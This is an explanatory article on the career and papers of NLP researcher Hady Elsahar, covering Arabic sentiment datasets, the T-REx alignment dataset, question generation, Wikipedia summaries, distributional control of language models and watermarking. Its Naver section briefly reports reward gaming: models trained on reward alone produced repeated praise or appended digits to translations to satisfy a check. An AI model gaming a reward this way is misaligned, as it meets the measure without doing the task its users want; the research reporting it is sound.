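# Hady Elsahar: career and main works, from knowledge graphs to Naver Labs Europe and Meta FAIR

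## Who is Hady Elsahar, and what posts has Elsahar held?

Hady Elsahar is a researcher in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Elsahar studied in Cairo, took a doctorate in France, worked at Naver Labs Europe (a French laboratory of the South Korean internet company Naver) and then joined Meta, the owner of Facebook. Elsahar's early research linked text to knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts. At Naver, Elsahar worked on controlling what language models write and helped to build multilingual models in open collaborations. Elsahar now works on watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated media so that software can recognise it later.

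The fullest list of Elsahar's degrees and employers is *Hady Elsahar*, an undated profile on The Org, a website of company organisation charts. Papers, project pages and one employer's conference programme give years for some of these steps, but the two Cairo degrees, the internships and the starting dates at Naver and Meta remain unconfirmed.

### Cairo

According to The Org, Elsahar holds a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from Ain Shams University and a master's from Nile University, both in the Cairo area. Elsahar was probably at Nile from around 2013 to 2015, since the university lists papers Elsahar wrote with Samhaa El-Beltagy in those years as its own.

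Elsahar and El-Beltagy worked on sentiment analysis, in which a program decides whether a piece of text, such as a hotel review, is favourable or unfavourable. One common tool is a sentiment lexicon, a list of words marked as praise or complaint. The existing Arabic lexicons covered mostly modern standard Arabic, the language of books and newspapers, but people on social media write in dialect, and the younger ones in slang that keeps changing. In *A Fully Automated Approach for Arabic Slang Lexicon Extraction from Microblogs*, ElSahar and El-Beltagy (2014) aimed to fill this gap with a procedure that had no manual step, so that anyone could run it again when the vocabulary changed. El-Beltagy later developed the work into a lexicon of Egyptian and standard Arabic, which still took two years of additions and checks by hand.

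A lexicon is only half of what a sentiment program needs. Most programs also learn from examples, meaning texts that already carry the right label, and the Arabic collections of the time were small, confined to one subject or closed to outsiders. ElSahar and El-Beltagy (2015), in *Building large arabic multi-domain resources for sentiment analysis*, gathered about 33,000 reviews from websites and drew new lexicons out of them. Elsahar put the files on the code-sharing site GitHub under the user name hadyelsahar, in *Large Multi-Domain Resources for Arabic Sentiment Analysis*, with these sizes:

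| Domain | Source of the reviews | Reviews | Lexicon entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | TripAdvisor | 15,572 | 218 |
| Restaurants | Qaym, TripAdvisor | 10,970 | 734 |
| Products | Souq | 4,272 | 369 |
| Attractions | TripAdvisor | 2,154 | – |
| Films | elCinema | 1,524 | 87 |
| Books | – | – | 874 |

The review files add up to 34,492, slightly more than the headline figure. Elsahar gives the lexicons' total as 1,913, but the five sizes sum to 2,282, and the difference is exactly the 369 entries for products. More importantly, the "multi-domain" collection is unbalanced. Hotels and restaurants account for more than three quarters of the reviews, so a program trained on all of them would mostly learn how people talk about rooms and meals. Software rather than human readers assigned the labels, which allowed two people to cover so many reviews but presumably left some labels wrong.

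Elsahar counts 615 experiments on these data. Each paired a learning algorithm (logistic regression, a support vector machine or one of three others) with a way of turning a review into numbers. The simplest way records which words occur. Another, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are frequent in one review and rare in the rest, and a variant of it weights a word by how unevenly it is split between positive and negative reviews. Some runs added features from the lexicons. Others tested whether including neutral reviews, or having equal numbers of each label, made a difference. The paper won third prize at CICLing 2015, a conference on computational linguistics. Closed data had been one of ElSahar and El-Beltagy's complaints about earlier work, so they released their datasets, code and results, which was probably more useful to other researchers than the prize.

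Elsahar's interest in knowledge graphs also goes back to these years. A knowledge graph is a database of facts about things and the relations between them, stored in a form that a program can search and combine. Weikum, Dong and colleagues (2020), in a survey of the field, treat "knowledge base" as another name for it, and many of Elsahar's papers use that name. Each fact is a triple of subject, predicate and object. *Wikidata through the Eyes of DBpedia* (Ismayilov, Kontokostas and colleagues, 2015) gives the example (Douglas Adams, spouse, Jane Belson) from Wikidata, the knowledge graph that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. A program can combine this triple with another whose subject is Belson to answer questions that no single sentence answers.

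In 2013 Elsahar joined Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to write open-source software. The host was DBpedia, a project that extracts structured content from Wikimedia's projects, according to its Google Summer of Code entry. DBpedia had been built by extracting facts from Wikipedia's pages, particularly from infoboxes, the summary panels beside many articles. Wikidata was new and was meant to supply the contents of those panels, so in *WikiData+DBpedia Idea proposal*, Elsahar (2013) offered to convert Wikidata into triples on DBpedia's own servers, with a live version that would pass on every change as it happened.

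The job is largely translation. Wikidata identifies Douglas Adams as Q42 and the relation "spouse" as P26. DBpedia uses readable names and its own fixed scheme of classes and relations, so somebody must match the numbers to the names and decide what to do where the two schemes don't correspond.

It is hard to tell how much of Elsahar's summer project survived. Bizer (2014), announcing that year's edition of DBpedia, credited the Wikidata extraction to Ali Ismayilov of the University of Bonn and thanked the Summer of Code students only as a group. In 2015, Ismayilov and colleagues produced the full dataset, which had more than a billion triples about some 132 million distinct resources. Their translation rules covered 77.2% of the uses of Wikidata's properties. Elsahar is not one of the five authors. It seems fair to credit Elsahar with an early attempt at the conversion, but not with the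 full dataset.

### Saint-Étienne and Wikipedia

Elsahar did a doctorate in Saint-Étienne, a city south-west of Lyon, supervised by Christophe Gravier and Frédérique Laforest. Accounts of this period give the institution as Laboratoire Hubert Curien, Université Jean Monnet or Université de Lyon, and all three are correct. Jean Monnet, the university of Saint-Étienne, runs the laboratory jointly with CNRS, the French national research organisation. It also belonged to Université de Lyon, a federation of universities and engineering schools in the two cities, and doctorates from member institutions carried the federation's name.

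Elsahar finished the dissertation in 2019, according to The Thesis Review, a podcast in which Sean Welleck interviews researchers about their dissertations. It dealt with converting between ordinary language and knowledge graphs. Data-to-text generation turns triples into sentences, so a triple recording the marriage of Douglas Adams and Jane Belson might become "Douglas Adams was married to Jane Belson". Relation extraction recovers the triple from the sentence. Relation discovery is harder because the program has no list of relations to look for and must detect that many sentences express the same one.

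The thesis keywords on theses.fr, the French national register of doctoral theses, also include question answering and the encoder-decoder architecture, in which one neural network turns the input into numbers and a second generates the output from them word by word. The best-known results from these years are T-REx, a large collection of sentences with the triples they express, and a method for generating questions from triples.

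The Org also mentions research internships at Bloomberg, IBM, Microsoft and other institutions, but gives no dates or order for them. Their subjects included sentiment analysis, which would fit Elsahar's time in either Cairo or France.

The same profile lists Elsahar as a researcher at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, working on an editing tool named Scribe. But Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, a collaborator, describes Scribe as a project with a Wikimedia grant for 2019/2020 and a team of two researchers and one software developer, which sounds more like outside work on a grant than a staff post.

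Scribe was a tool for people who write Wikipedia in languages where it has little content. Someone starting an article there often has few similar articles to use as a guide to structure, and new editors who struggle with a first article tend not to write a second. The editor picks a topic, and Scribe suggests section headings and references in the editor's own language. The team tried it with the Arabic and Catalan Wikipedias. The project also produced a service that reports which news publishers Wikipedia cites, as a possible clue to how far a publisher can be trusted.

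Scribe was part of a broader shift in Elsahar's interests toward multilingual processing and languages with few resources. On The Thesis Review, Elsahar and Welleck discussed how the doctoral work had led to this shift. The Arabic datasets suggest, though, that Elsahar had these interests from the start.

### Naver Labs Europe and Meta

Elsahar was at Naver Labs Europe by December 2021. The laboratory's programme for a conference that month, NAVER LABS Europe (2021), includes a session on moving from one language to many. Elsahar ran the session with a colleague, Vassilina Nikoulina, as part of an event of BigScience, an open collaboration to build a multilingual language model. The programme also includes a paper Elsahar wrote with Bryan Eikema, Germán Kruszewski and Marc Dymetman. The Org lists Elsahar as a senior research scientist at Naver who co-led work on controlled language generation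 and large language models.

A language model assigns probabilities to texts. After the words "The capital of Egypt is", a good model gives "Cairo" a high probability and "purple" a very low one. The model can generate text by repeatedly drawing a likely next word and adding it to the text. Its output reflects the text it was trained on, which may not suit a particular use. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the model further for a specific purpose. A hospital might take a model trained on general web pages and train it on several thousand discharge letters so that it writes in their style. At Naver, Elsahar and colleagues worked on distributional control, a kind of fine-tuning that targets a statistic of the outputs as a whole, such as having half of all generated biographies be about women.

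It is less clear when Elsahar moved to Meta. Elsahar's profile on Hugging Face (*hady elsahar*), a site where researchers share models, lists the groups "AI at Meta", "Meta Llama" and BigScience, but gives no dates. At Meta, Elsahar has worked on speech translation and watermarking. The Org gives Elsahar's current title as staff research scientist, responsible for a team working on content provenance, which concerns where a piece of media came from and whether AI made it.

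A watermark in this sense is a signal that people do not notice but a detector can find. For example, software might shift the brightness of an image's pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern spread over the whole picture. A program built to detect the pattern can then report that the image came from a certain generator, ideally even after someone has cropped or compressed it.

Elsahar's 2026 publications fit the job title listed on The Org. Elsahar and eight co-authors wrote *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (January 2026), which is cited in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026). Eight of the nine, including Elsahar, also wrote *Geometric Image Synchronization With Deep Watermarking*, a 2026 conference paper cited in *What Breaks Local Watermarks* (2026). Nearly the same group wrote *Pixel Seal*, on watermarks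 for images and video. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites both *Pixel Seal* and Meta Seal, the open-source watermarking collection of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory.

These citations show a stable team but do not by themselves prove who employs its members. Elsahar very likely still works for Meta, since both an undated profile and a run of joint papers into 2026 suggest it. *We Can Hide More Bits* (December 2025) slightly supports the claim that Elsahar leads a team, because it lists Elsahar last of four authors, and in this field the last place usually goes to the senior author.

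## What did the doctoral work contribute to linking text and knowledge graphs?

A program that turns sentences into triples, or triples into sentences, has to learn from examples that pair the two. These pairings, called alignments, record that a given sentence expresses a given triple, and good ones were scarce around 2017. Google had released 60,000 sentences with hand-checked triples, but they covered only five relations. Another dataset matched *New York Times* articles with Freebase, an older knowledge graph, but almost a third of its 39,000 alignments concerned a single relation between places and countries. Elsahar's doctoral work addressed this shortage, first by building a much bigger collection, T-REx, and then by writing programs that can handle relations or names missing from the training examples.

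In Saint-Étienne, Elsahar worked with his supervisors, Gravier and Laforest, and a student intern, Arslen Remaci. His collaborators at the University of Southampton were the doctoral student Pavlos Vougiouklis, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, the lecturer Jonathon Hare and the professor Elena Simperl. The T-REx project page, *A Large Scale Alignment of Natural Language with Knowledge Base Triples*, credits WDAqua, an EU-funded training network on answering questions with web data.

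### T-REx

T-REx relies on distant supervision, a method Mintz and colleagues had applied to relation extraction in 2009. It replaces the human annotator with a rule. If the knowledge graph has a triple linking two entities, and a sentence mentions both, the rule counts the sentence as expressing the triple. Errors arise because the rule doesn't check whether the sentence states the relation between the entities. For example, "Jonathan Swift was born in Dublin, Ireland" mentions Dublin and Ireland, so the rule also matches it with the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital, which the sentence doesn't state. *HeRE* (2026), a Hebrew dataset built in the same way, describes such co-occurrence as only a weak signal.

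In 2018 Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, in *T-REx*, applied variants of this rule to 4.6 million English Wikipedia abstracts (the opening passages of articles) and 144 million Wikidata triples. Each abstract goes through a series of programs:

1. A reader splits the text into sentences and words.
2. An entity linker finds names and connects each to its entry in the knowledge graph, and another tool puts dates into a standard format.
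3. A predicate linker looks for phrases that match the name of a relation or one of its aliases.
4. A coreference step works out which pronouns stand for the subject of the article, with the help of facts such as gender.
5. An aligner decides which triples go with which sentence.

The team wrote three aligners and compared them on a short paragraph about David Bowie. The first sentence describes Bowie as an English singer who later worked as an actor. The second gives his birthplace, Brixton, London, and his parents' names, Margaret Mary and Haywood Stenton.

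AllEnt tries every pair of entities in a sentence, including pronouns that refer to the article's subject. It finds Bowie's occupation and parents, and also that Brixton is in London, a fact that doesn't involve Bowie. But it also falsely aligns the same sentence with two facts the paragraph doesn't mention, one about the parents' divorce and one giving London as the place where Margaret Mary died.

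An encyclopedia article tends to name its subject once and then refer to it as "he" or "the band", which entity linkers often miss. NoSub therefore treats every sentence of the abstract as about the article's subject and looks only for the other entity. It can't produce the divorce triple, because Bowie is not part of it, and it misses the triple linking Brixton and London for the same reason.

SPO, the strictest, requires the subject, the object and a phrase for the relation. It keeps Bowie's work as an actor, since "worked as" matches the relation "occupation", but drops his nationality because the paragraph has no phrase for that relation.

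| Aligner | Alignments | Relations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllEnt | 11.1 million | 633 | 88% |
| NoSub | 5.2 million | 642 | 97.8% |
| SPO | 1.2 million | 336 | 95.7% |

The accuracy figures come from a crowdsourced test of 2,600 alignments in 700 abstracts. At least five people judged each alignment, and the majority decided. One question in four had a known answer, and the team excluded anyone who got fewer than 80% of those right.

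The two figures T-REx became known for, 11 million alignments and 97.8% accuracy, come from different aligners. AllEnt produced the 11 million alignments, but if the sample is representative, about 1.3 million of them are wrong, which is more than SPO produced in total. NoSub reached 97.8% accuracy but produced less than half as many alignments as AllEnt. SPO records where in the text the subject appears, which NoSub doesn't, so SPO is more useful for training programs that have to point to the words expressing a fact.

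In the test, AllEnt was right every time on dates of birth, but only 40% of the time on capitals and 14% on shared borders. Sentences about geography often list several places, and the knowledge graph has many relations between them.

The test was also more lenient than it looks, because people judged whether the document stated the triple, while the dataset assigns triples to sentences. In the sample record on the project page, NoSub aligned the triple (Andorra, official language, Catalan) with the first sentence of the article on Andorra. The word "Catalan" at the recorded position only introduces the country's name in that language, and the article states the official language several sentences later. A judge who saw the whole abstract would rightly mark the triple as present, even though the alignment points to the wrong sentence. The accuracy by sentence is therefore probably lower than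 97.8%, though one record isn't enough to estimate by how much.

Elsahar and colleagues describe T-REx as two orders of magnitude larger than the largest collection available. That is about right compared with TAC-KBP, which has 122,000 alignments. Their comparison also includes FB15K-237, which has 2.7 million alignments but lacks the original text, so nobody could use it to train a program that writes sentences.

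### Writing questions about unfamiliar relations

Elsahar next worked on generating questions from triples. Question-answering systems learn from questions with known answers, and a common source is SimpleQuestions, a set of 100,000 questions that people wrote from Freebase triples. It has no examples for 75% of Freebase's relations. In *Zero-Shot Question Generation from Knowledge Graphs for Unseen Predicates and Entity Types*, Elsahar, Gravier and Laforest (2018) tried to fill this gap with a program that writes the questions. "Zero-shot" means that the program was trained without any questions about the relation it is given.

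The program is an encoder-decoder network. Its fact encoder turns the subject, predicate and object into lists of 200 numbers each and joins them end to end:

*h* = [*h*(subject); *h*(predicate); *h*(object)]

The numbers come from TransE, which represents a relation as a step from one entity to another in a space of many dimensions. TransE learns from the graph alone, so even a relation with no training questions gets its numbers, and similar relations get similar ones. A network trained to generate questions about the language of a film can then generate them about the language of a television programme. It has much less relevant information to use when the training questions contain nothing similar.

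For those cases the team added textual contexts, short phrases that supply vocabulary. The phrase for the relation comes from distant supervision. Software collects Wikipedia sentences that mention both entities, reduces each sentence to the words that grammatically connect the two entities, and keeps the most frequent pattern. For the relation between a spacecraft and its manufacturer, the result is "was spacecraft developed by". Two more phrases name the types of the subject and the object. Separate encoders read the phrases, and an attention mechanism reweights their words each time the decoder produces a word.

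The decoder can also copy words from these phrases. Suppose a triple links a musician to the disease that killed them. The phrases are "death by" for the relation, "musical artist" for the subject and "disease" for the object. When the team prepared the training data, software replaced any word of a question that also occurred in a phrase with a placeholder recording the phrase and the part of speech. The question then reads:

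*What caused the (noun from the relation phrase) of the (noun from the subject's type) (subject)?*

A final step puts the words back, giving "What caused the death of the artist", followed by the musician's name. Earlier methods copied words by their position in the source, such as the third word. Copying by part of speech works better for new relations because the decoder can select "the noun from the relation phrase" even if that noun was not in its training data.

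The team scored the questions with BLEU, which measures how much a program's text overlaps with a human-written reference. BLEU takes the share of the program's short word sequences that also occur in the reference and lowers the score if the output is too short. BLEU-4 uses sequences of one to four words, and a perfect match scores 100. The team split the relations in ten ways so that no relation in the test set appeared in training.

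| What was missing from training | Earlier encoder-decoder | New model with copying |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | 28.71 ± 2.35 | 31.1 ± 2.46 |
| Subject type | 42.14 ± 2.05 | 42.2 ± 2.0 |
| Object type | 37.79 ± 2.65 | 38.02 ± 1.9 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the ten splits. On new relations, the gain of 2.39 points is about as large as the standard deviation. The gain could still be reliable if the new model won on nearly every split, but Elsahar and colleagues report only averages and standard deviations, not results for each split. On new entity types, where the relation was usually familiar and the older model already did well, there was practically no gain.

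The difference between the models was much clearer when four people read questions about 100 facts and noted whether each question expressed the relation. The older model's questions did so in 6% of cases and the new model's in 46%. BLEU scores largely failed to reflect this difference because word overlap with a reference question doesn't show whether a question asks about the right thing. For an asteroid whose reference question was "where can 5260 philvron be found?", the older model asked about something the asteroid "wrote". The new model produced "which star system contains the star system body 5260 philvron?", which is clumsy but asks for the right fact.

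The new model's questions were often clumsy, scoring 2.61 on a five-point scale of naturalness, against 3.14 for the older model's. But most of the gain in accuracy came without any loss of naturalness. A third version, which could copy only from the entity types, expressed the relation in 37% of questions and had the highest naturalness score, 3.21. Adding the relation phrase raised accuracy by another nine points but made the questions less natural. Type names consist mostly of nouns, which fit into many sentences, whereas relation phrases bring in verbs and prepositions that often don't.

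The version with types alone would suit a quiz for human readers, while training data for a question-answering system should probably favour the right relation over good style. Even then, more than half of the questions failed to express the relation, so a system trained on them would learn some wrong pairings. The paper did not test the new questions by training a question-answering system on them, so their practical value remained unknown.

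### Summaries for the Arabic and Esperanto Wikipedias

Rare names cause the same kind of trouble as rare relations, especially in languages with little text to learn from. Arabic is the fifth most spoken language in the world, but at the time its Wikipedia had 541,000 articles, compared with 5.5 million in English. Esperanto, an invented language with a small, devoted community, had 242,000.

Wikimedia already had a partial remedy, the ArticlePlaceholder, which Kaffee had worked on in a bachelor's thesis. If a topic has facts in Wikidata but no article in the reader's language, the placeholder displays the facts as a table. In *Learning to Generate Wikipedia Summaries for Underserved Languages from Wikidata* (2018), Kaffee, Elsahar and colleagues wanted to add an opening sentence for an editor to build on. Kaffee, Elsahar and Vougiouklis contributed equally to the paper.

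The program encodes all the triples about a topic, combines them and writes a sentence word by word. For rare names, it uses placeholders that refer to a relation. For example, the Esperanto sentence "Floridia estas komunumo de Italio" means that the town of Floridia is a municipality of Italy. In training, "Italio" can be replaced with a placeholder for "the object of the country relation". The network learns where a country belongs in the sentence, and the triple supplies its name. Because the program doesn't translate from English, it can pick up the style of each Wikipedia and cover topics missing from the English one, which made up 30.5% of the Arabic set.

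The network scored 39.51 on BLEU-4 in Arabic and 34.95 in Esperanto. The strongest rival method, which finds the most similar topic in the training data and reuses its sentence with the names swapped, scored 32.51 and 32.41. The lead in Esperanto is modest, and the rival method scored higher on single-word overlap. The placeholders raised the network's score by only 0.31 points in Arabic and 0.10 in Esperanto, but they raised the rival method's score by six to eight points, presumably because a reused sentence is of little use with the wrong names in it.

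The more informative evidence comes from people. In *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2018), Kaffee, Elsahar and Vougiouklis asked 54 readers to rate sentences from the program, from Wikipedia and from news sites. For fluency the program's sentences averaged 4.7 out of 6 in Arabic and 4.5 in Esperanto, close to the human-written ones. Readers also said whether each sentence could be part of a Wikipedia article:

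| Source of the sentence | "Yes" in Arabic | "Yes" in Esperanto |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 77% | 69% |
| Wikipedia | 77% | 84% |
| News | 35% | 52% |

Wikipedia editors then received the program's sentence and the triples for 30 topics and wrote a short paragraph on each. They could copy the sentence or ignore it. Kaffee and colleagues measured how much of it the editors kept, counting only runs of at least three words. In Arabic, editors kept at least a third of the sentence in 79% of cases and at least two thirds in 45%. In Esperanto, the figures were 93% and 79%. The Arabic sentences had 2.2 times as many gaps as the Esperanto ones where the program lacked a word, often a foreign name, and editors tended to rewrite or delete those parts.

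These results are encouraging for such a small dataset, but the readers judged style rather than truth. The reuse figures are better evidence because editors had the facts beside them. Still, people are more likely to use a text a researcher has just shown them than one they find in daily editing. Scribe, the 2019 follow-on project, gave editors headings and references for an article and left them to write the sentences. This avoided the missing words, but editors no longer received the finished sentence they had been so willing to reuse.

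### What became of T-REx

The best-known use of T-REx is testing what language models know. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) took 41 of its relations, with at most 1,000 facts for each, and wrote a fill-in-the-blank sentence for every relation. A model passes an item in their test, LAMA, if it ranks the right word first. BERT-large, a leading model at the time, passed on 32.3% of the T-REx facts, while a conventional relation extractor with generous help in matching names got 33.8%. The result drew attention because nobody had trained BERT to store facts. But always giving the most common answer for the relation would have got 22%, so a fair part of BERT's score probably needed no knowledge of the particular subject.

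Some items were also too easy, such as one about what Hamburg Airport is named after. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) therefore also used a harder version of the test that left out facts a model could guess from the names. According to *BEAR* (2024), later research focused almost entirely on the T-REx part of LAMA.

Alignment errors do little harm in such a test, because the triple comes from Wikidata and is usually true whether or not the sentence states it. But the confusion over accuracy carried over into *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024), which objected that the harder version of LAMA kept only NoSub's triples, and added those from the other aligners on the grounds that all three were accurate. The paper swaps the accuracy figures for those two, giving AllEnt 96% and SPO 88%, so AllEnt, the largest source of extra triples, was less reliable than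 the paper assumed.

Errors matter more in fact tracing, which looks for the training texts that taught a model a fact. T-REx serves as the reference for which sentences state which facts. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) used 1.2 million of its facts and 19.6 million sentences, and warned of noise in the labels. Searching by keywords or by similarity of meaning was best at finding sentences that state a fact. But further training on those sentences changed the model's answer less than training on sentences chosen by a method that estimates influence on the model. T-REx's own matching sentences also had a smaller effect than those chosen by influence, so a text that states a fact doesn't necessarily do the most to teach it to a model.

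T-REx was still used in 2025 and 2026, more often as one test among several. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drew 5,000 questions from it to test a system that searches knowledge graphs. *DATE-LM* (2025) had to rephrase the prompts of FTRACE, a fact-tracing test based on T-REx, because the originals suited older models that fill in blanks. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used FTRACE to check that their improved method worked on outside data, where it raised scores by up to 4.9 times. They invented facts for their main experiments because a real fact may have appeared anywhere in a model's earlier training data.

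*A systematic review of relation extraction task since the emergence of Transformers* (2025) calls T-REx a milestone in scale. That scale was no longer exceptional by 2026, when Shen, Lai and colleagues linked Wikidata to 3.01 billion pieces of evidence in 316 languages in *FactNet*. They criticise T-REx for covering only English, for false matches in sentences with several entities, and for making it impossible to find the exact evidence again in Wikipedia's source files. The first two criticisms are fair, though the second applies mainly to AllEnt. The third needs qualifying because T-REx stores its own copy of each text with character positions for the entities.

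FactNet also has more in common with T-REx than the criticism suggests. It looks for a triple's object only on the page about the subject, which is essentially NoSub's rule. Where it matches the object through a link, human checkers found 97.3% of the evidence correct, very close to NoSub's 97.8%. Shen and colleagues also estimated that their method misses about 24% of the facts. The T-REx paper has no such estimate, so users can't tell from its accuracy figures how many facts the aligners overlooked.

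Other recent datasets keep the simple matching and add a language model to check the results. *HeRE* starts with every Hebrew passage that mentions two related entities, much like AllEnt, and then filters out the false matches. *Wikidata Reference* (Hertling and Mihindukulasooriya, 2025) uses the web pages that Wikidata cites as sources for its facts instead of Wikipedia. Language models searched 458,000 triple-page pairs for a passage that states the triple, and 80,500 alignments passed the checks. That is less than 1% of AllEnt's total, but the sources include news articles, government reports and scientific writing, which T-REx does not cover.

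## What did Elsahar work on at Naver Labs Europe and in BigScience?

The programs from Elsahar's doctorate generated single sentences from given facts. At Naver Labs Europe, Elsahar worked on models that already generated fluent text but whose overall output was skewed. One was GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, further trained on Wikipedia biographies. Only about 7% of the biographies it generated were about women. This imbalance exists only across the whole set of biographies, so a method that scores texts one at a time can't correct it.

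Elsahar's main collaborator on this problem was Marc Dymetman, a colleague at Naver. Muhammad Khalifa of Cairo University and later Tomasz Korbak of the University of Sussex worked on it as interns. Germán Kruszewski, also at Naver, joined for the papers with Korbak.

### Distributional control

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman set out a general method for such problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave a talk on it at ICLR 2021, a leading machine-learning conference.

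The user chooses some features of a text and the average value each should have. A feature φ(*x*) might be 1 if the text *x* is about a woman and 0 if it isn't, with a target average of 0.5. Many models would meet this target, including a useless one that alternates between the same two biographies, one of a woman and one of a man. Khalifa and colleagues therefore look for the distribution *p* that meets the targets while staying as close as possible to the original model *a*, to keep its fluency and variety.

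They measure closeness by KL divergence:

*D*(*p*, *a*) = Σ *p*(*x*) · ln [*p*(*x*) / *a*(*x*)]

The sum takes the logarithm of how many times more probable each possible text is under *p* than under *a*, and averages these logarithms, weighting each text by its probability under *p*. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

If any distribution can meet the targets, exactly one is closest to *a*. When the targets are averages such as 50%, it has this form:

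*p*(*x*) ∝ *a*(*x*) · exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(*x*))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the scores on the right must be divided by their total, *Z*, to become probabilities. Each feature has its own number λ, which makes texts with that feature more probable if it is positive and less probable if it is negative.

If 10% of a model's biographies are about women and the target is 50%, the biographies of women must weigh as much in total as the other 90%. Each therefore needs a weight of e^λ = 9, which makes λ about 2.2. The total *Z* is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. After division by *Z*, each biography of a woman is 9/1.8 = 5 times as probable as before, and each of the others is 0.56 times as probable. The KL divergence from the original model *a* is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln 0.56, or about 0.51 nats. It would be about 46 nats for a model that met the target by always using the same biography of a woman, if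 *a* gave that text a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

The formula does not change the relative probabilities of texts within each group. If one biography of a woman was twice as probable as another, it still is. The method therefore corrects how often a model writes about women but not what it writes about them. If the original model's biographies focused on women's marriages and men's careers, those from the ideal *p* would too.

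Some requirements apply to every text, for example that all the biographies must be about scientists. No finite λ can guarantee this, because the exponential never reduces a failing text's probability to zero. If all the requirements are strict in this way, the solution is *p*(*x*) ∝ *a*(*x*)*b*(*x*), where *b*(*x*) is 1 if the text meets them all and 0 otherwise. When some requirements are strict and others concern averages, Khalifa and colleagues keep the exponential form and approximate the strict ones with large values of λ.

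With several features, simple algebra no longer gives the λs, because the features overlap. Making sports biographies rarer, for instance, may also change the share of women. The team estimates them by sampling:

1. The original model generates a large batch of texts, and software records the features of each.
2. For a trial set of λs, each text gets the weight exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(*x*)). The weighted average of each feature estimates what *p* would produce.
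3. An optimiser adjusts the λs until these averages are near the targets.

This formula defines *p*, but it only scores finished texts, and a language model has to give a probability for each next word. The team trains a new model, π, to approximate *p*, using an algorithm called distributional policy gradient (DPG) that Dymetman had published with Tetiana Parshakova and Jean-Marc Andreoli in 2019. A sampler *q* generates a text, and training raises the text's probability under π in proportion to *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *P* is the score before division by *Z*. At first *q* is the original model, so in the example a biography of a woman counts nine times as much as any other.

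The 2019 algorithm replaced *q* with π whenever π did better on a held-out set of example texts. Khalifa and colleagues had no such set, so their version replaces *q* whenever π is closer to *p* in KL divergence than *q* is. Updating the sampler *q* helps most with rare features. If the sampler produces a required word only once in 10,000 texts, π has almost no examples to learn from. A slightly improved sampler produces the word more often, which speeds up the next round of training.

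### How close it came to the targets

The biography experiments set targets for gender, for topic and for both together:

| Experiment | Feature | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four topics at once | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Sports biographies | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
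| | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| Science biographies | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

The share of women rose fivefold but stayed 13 points below the target. Business and sports ended close to their targets. Every feature that had to become more common fell short, especially science, which was the rarest at the start.

Some of the gap may have arisen before π was trained. The team stopped adjusting the λs once the squared distance from the targets was below 0.01, which allows a single feature to be almost 10 points off. The *p* that π was trained to approximate could therefore have had only about 40% women. An error of that size can't explain the 20-point shortfall for science, so most of that gap must come from the training.

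The team also ran 17 experiments with strict requirements, such as including a given word or getting the label "very positive" from a classifier. These allowed them to compare distributional control with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a high reward. Training on the reward alone soon satisfied the requirement but produced strings of repeated praise. A method by Ziegler and colleagues, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, satisfied the requirements slightly more often than distributional control. But in the "very positive" test, two sentences accounted for nearly 80% of its 10,000 samples. Distributional control produced much more varied text, though it too did not satisfy the requirements every time.

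Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021) suggested in *Debiasing large pretrained language models using distributional control*, a plain account for Naver's website, that meeting the requirements and staying near the original model may be competing aims. That explanation seems incomplete. The ideal distribution *p* meets the targets in full at the smallest possible distance from the original model, and going from 7.4% to 50% women requires a shift of only about 0.65 nats. The harder problem is getting the trained model π to reach *p*. In a test that supports this view, the team generated a million texts over two days, kept the roughly 5,000 that contained the word "amazing" and trained GPT-2 on them in the ordinary way. The resulting model used the word even less reliably than theirs did. GPT-2 may be poor at learning to put a given word somewhere in a text.

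### Summaries, code and reinforcement learning

The first version of the method worked only for models that generate text without an input. A summariser or translator needs a different target distribution for each input. In *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021, presented at ICML in 2022), Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues defined these distributions and trained one model to match them on average.

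The total *Z* now differs between inputs. If half of the possible summaries of one article pass the test, its *Z* is 0.5, while an article for which only one in a thousand passes has a *Z* of 0.001. If the team didn't divide by *Z*, the first article would dominate the training. They estimate *Z* for each input from a batch of outputs.

They tried this on small models. For translation into French, they required number words such as "two" to become digits, and the success rate rose from 0.6% to about 70%. Training on reward alone also met this requirement, but by adding all the digits to the end of the translation. Summaries had to name at least four people, places or other entities, all of them present in the source article. After training, the summaries named more entities, a larger share of which were in the source, and were closer to human-written ones. For Python code, the share of functions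 that compiled rose from around 40% to around 65%.

These tests check only part of what a user wants. A summary can name the right people but misstate what they did, and a function that compiles may still compute the wrong answer. Korbak and colleagues also used only strict requirements in this version, which every output should meet, and left targets such as 50% of outputs to future work.

At the NeurIPS conference in 2022, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, examined how their approach relates to reinforcement learning with a penalty. That method maximises the average of

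*r*(*x*) − β · ln [π(*x*) / *a*(*x*)]

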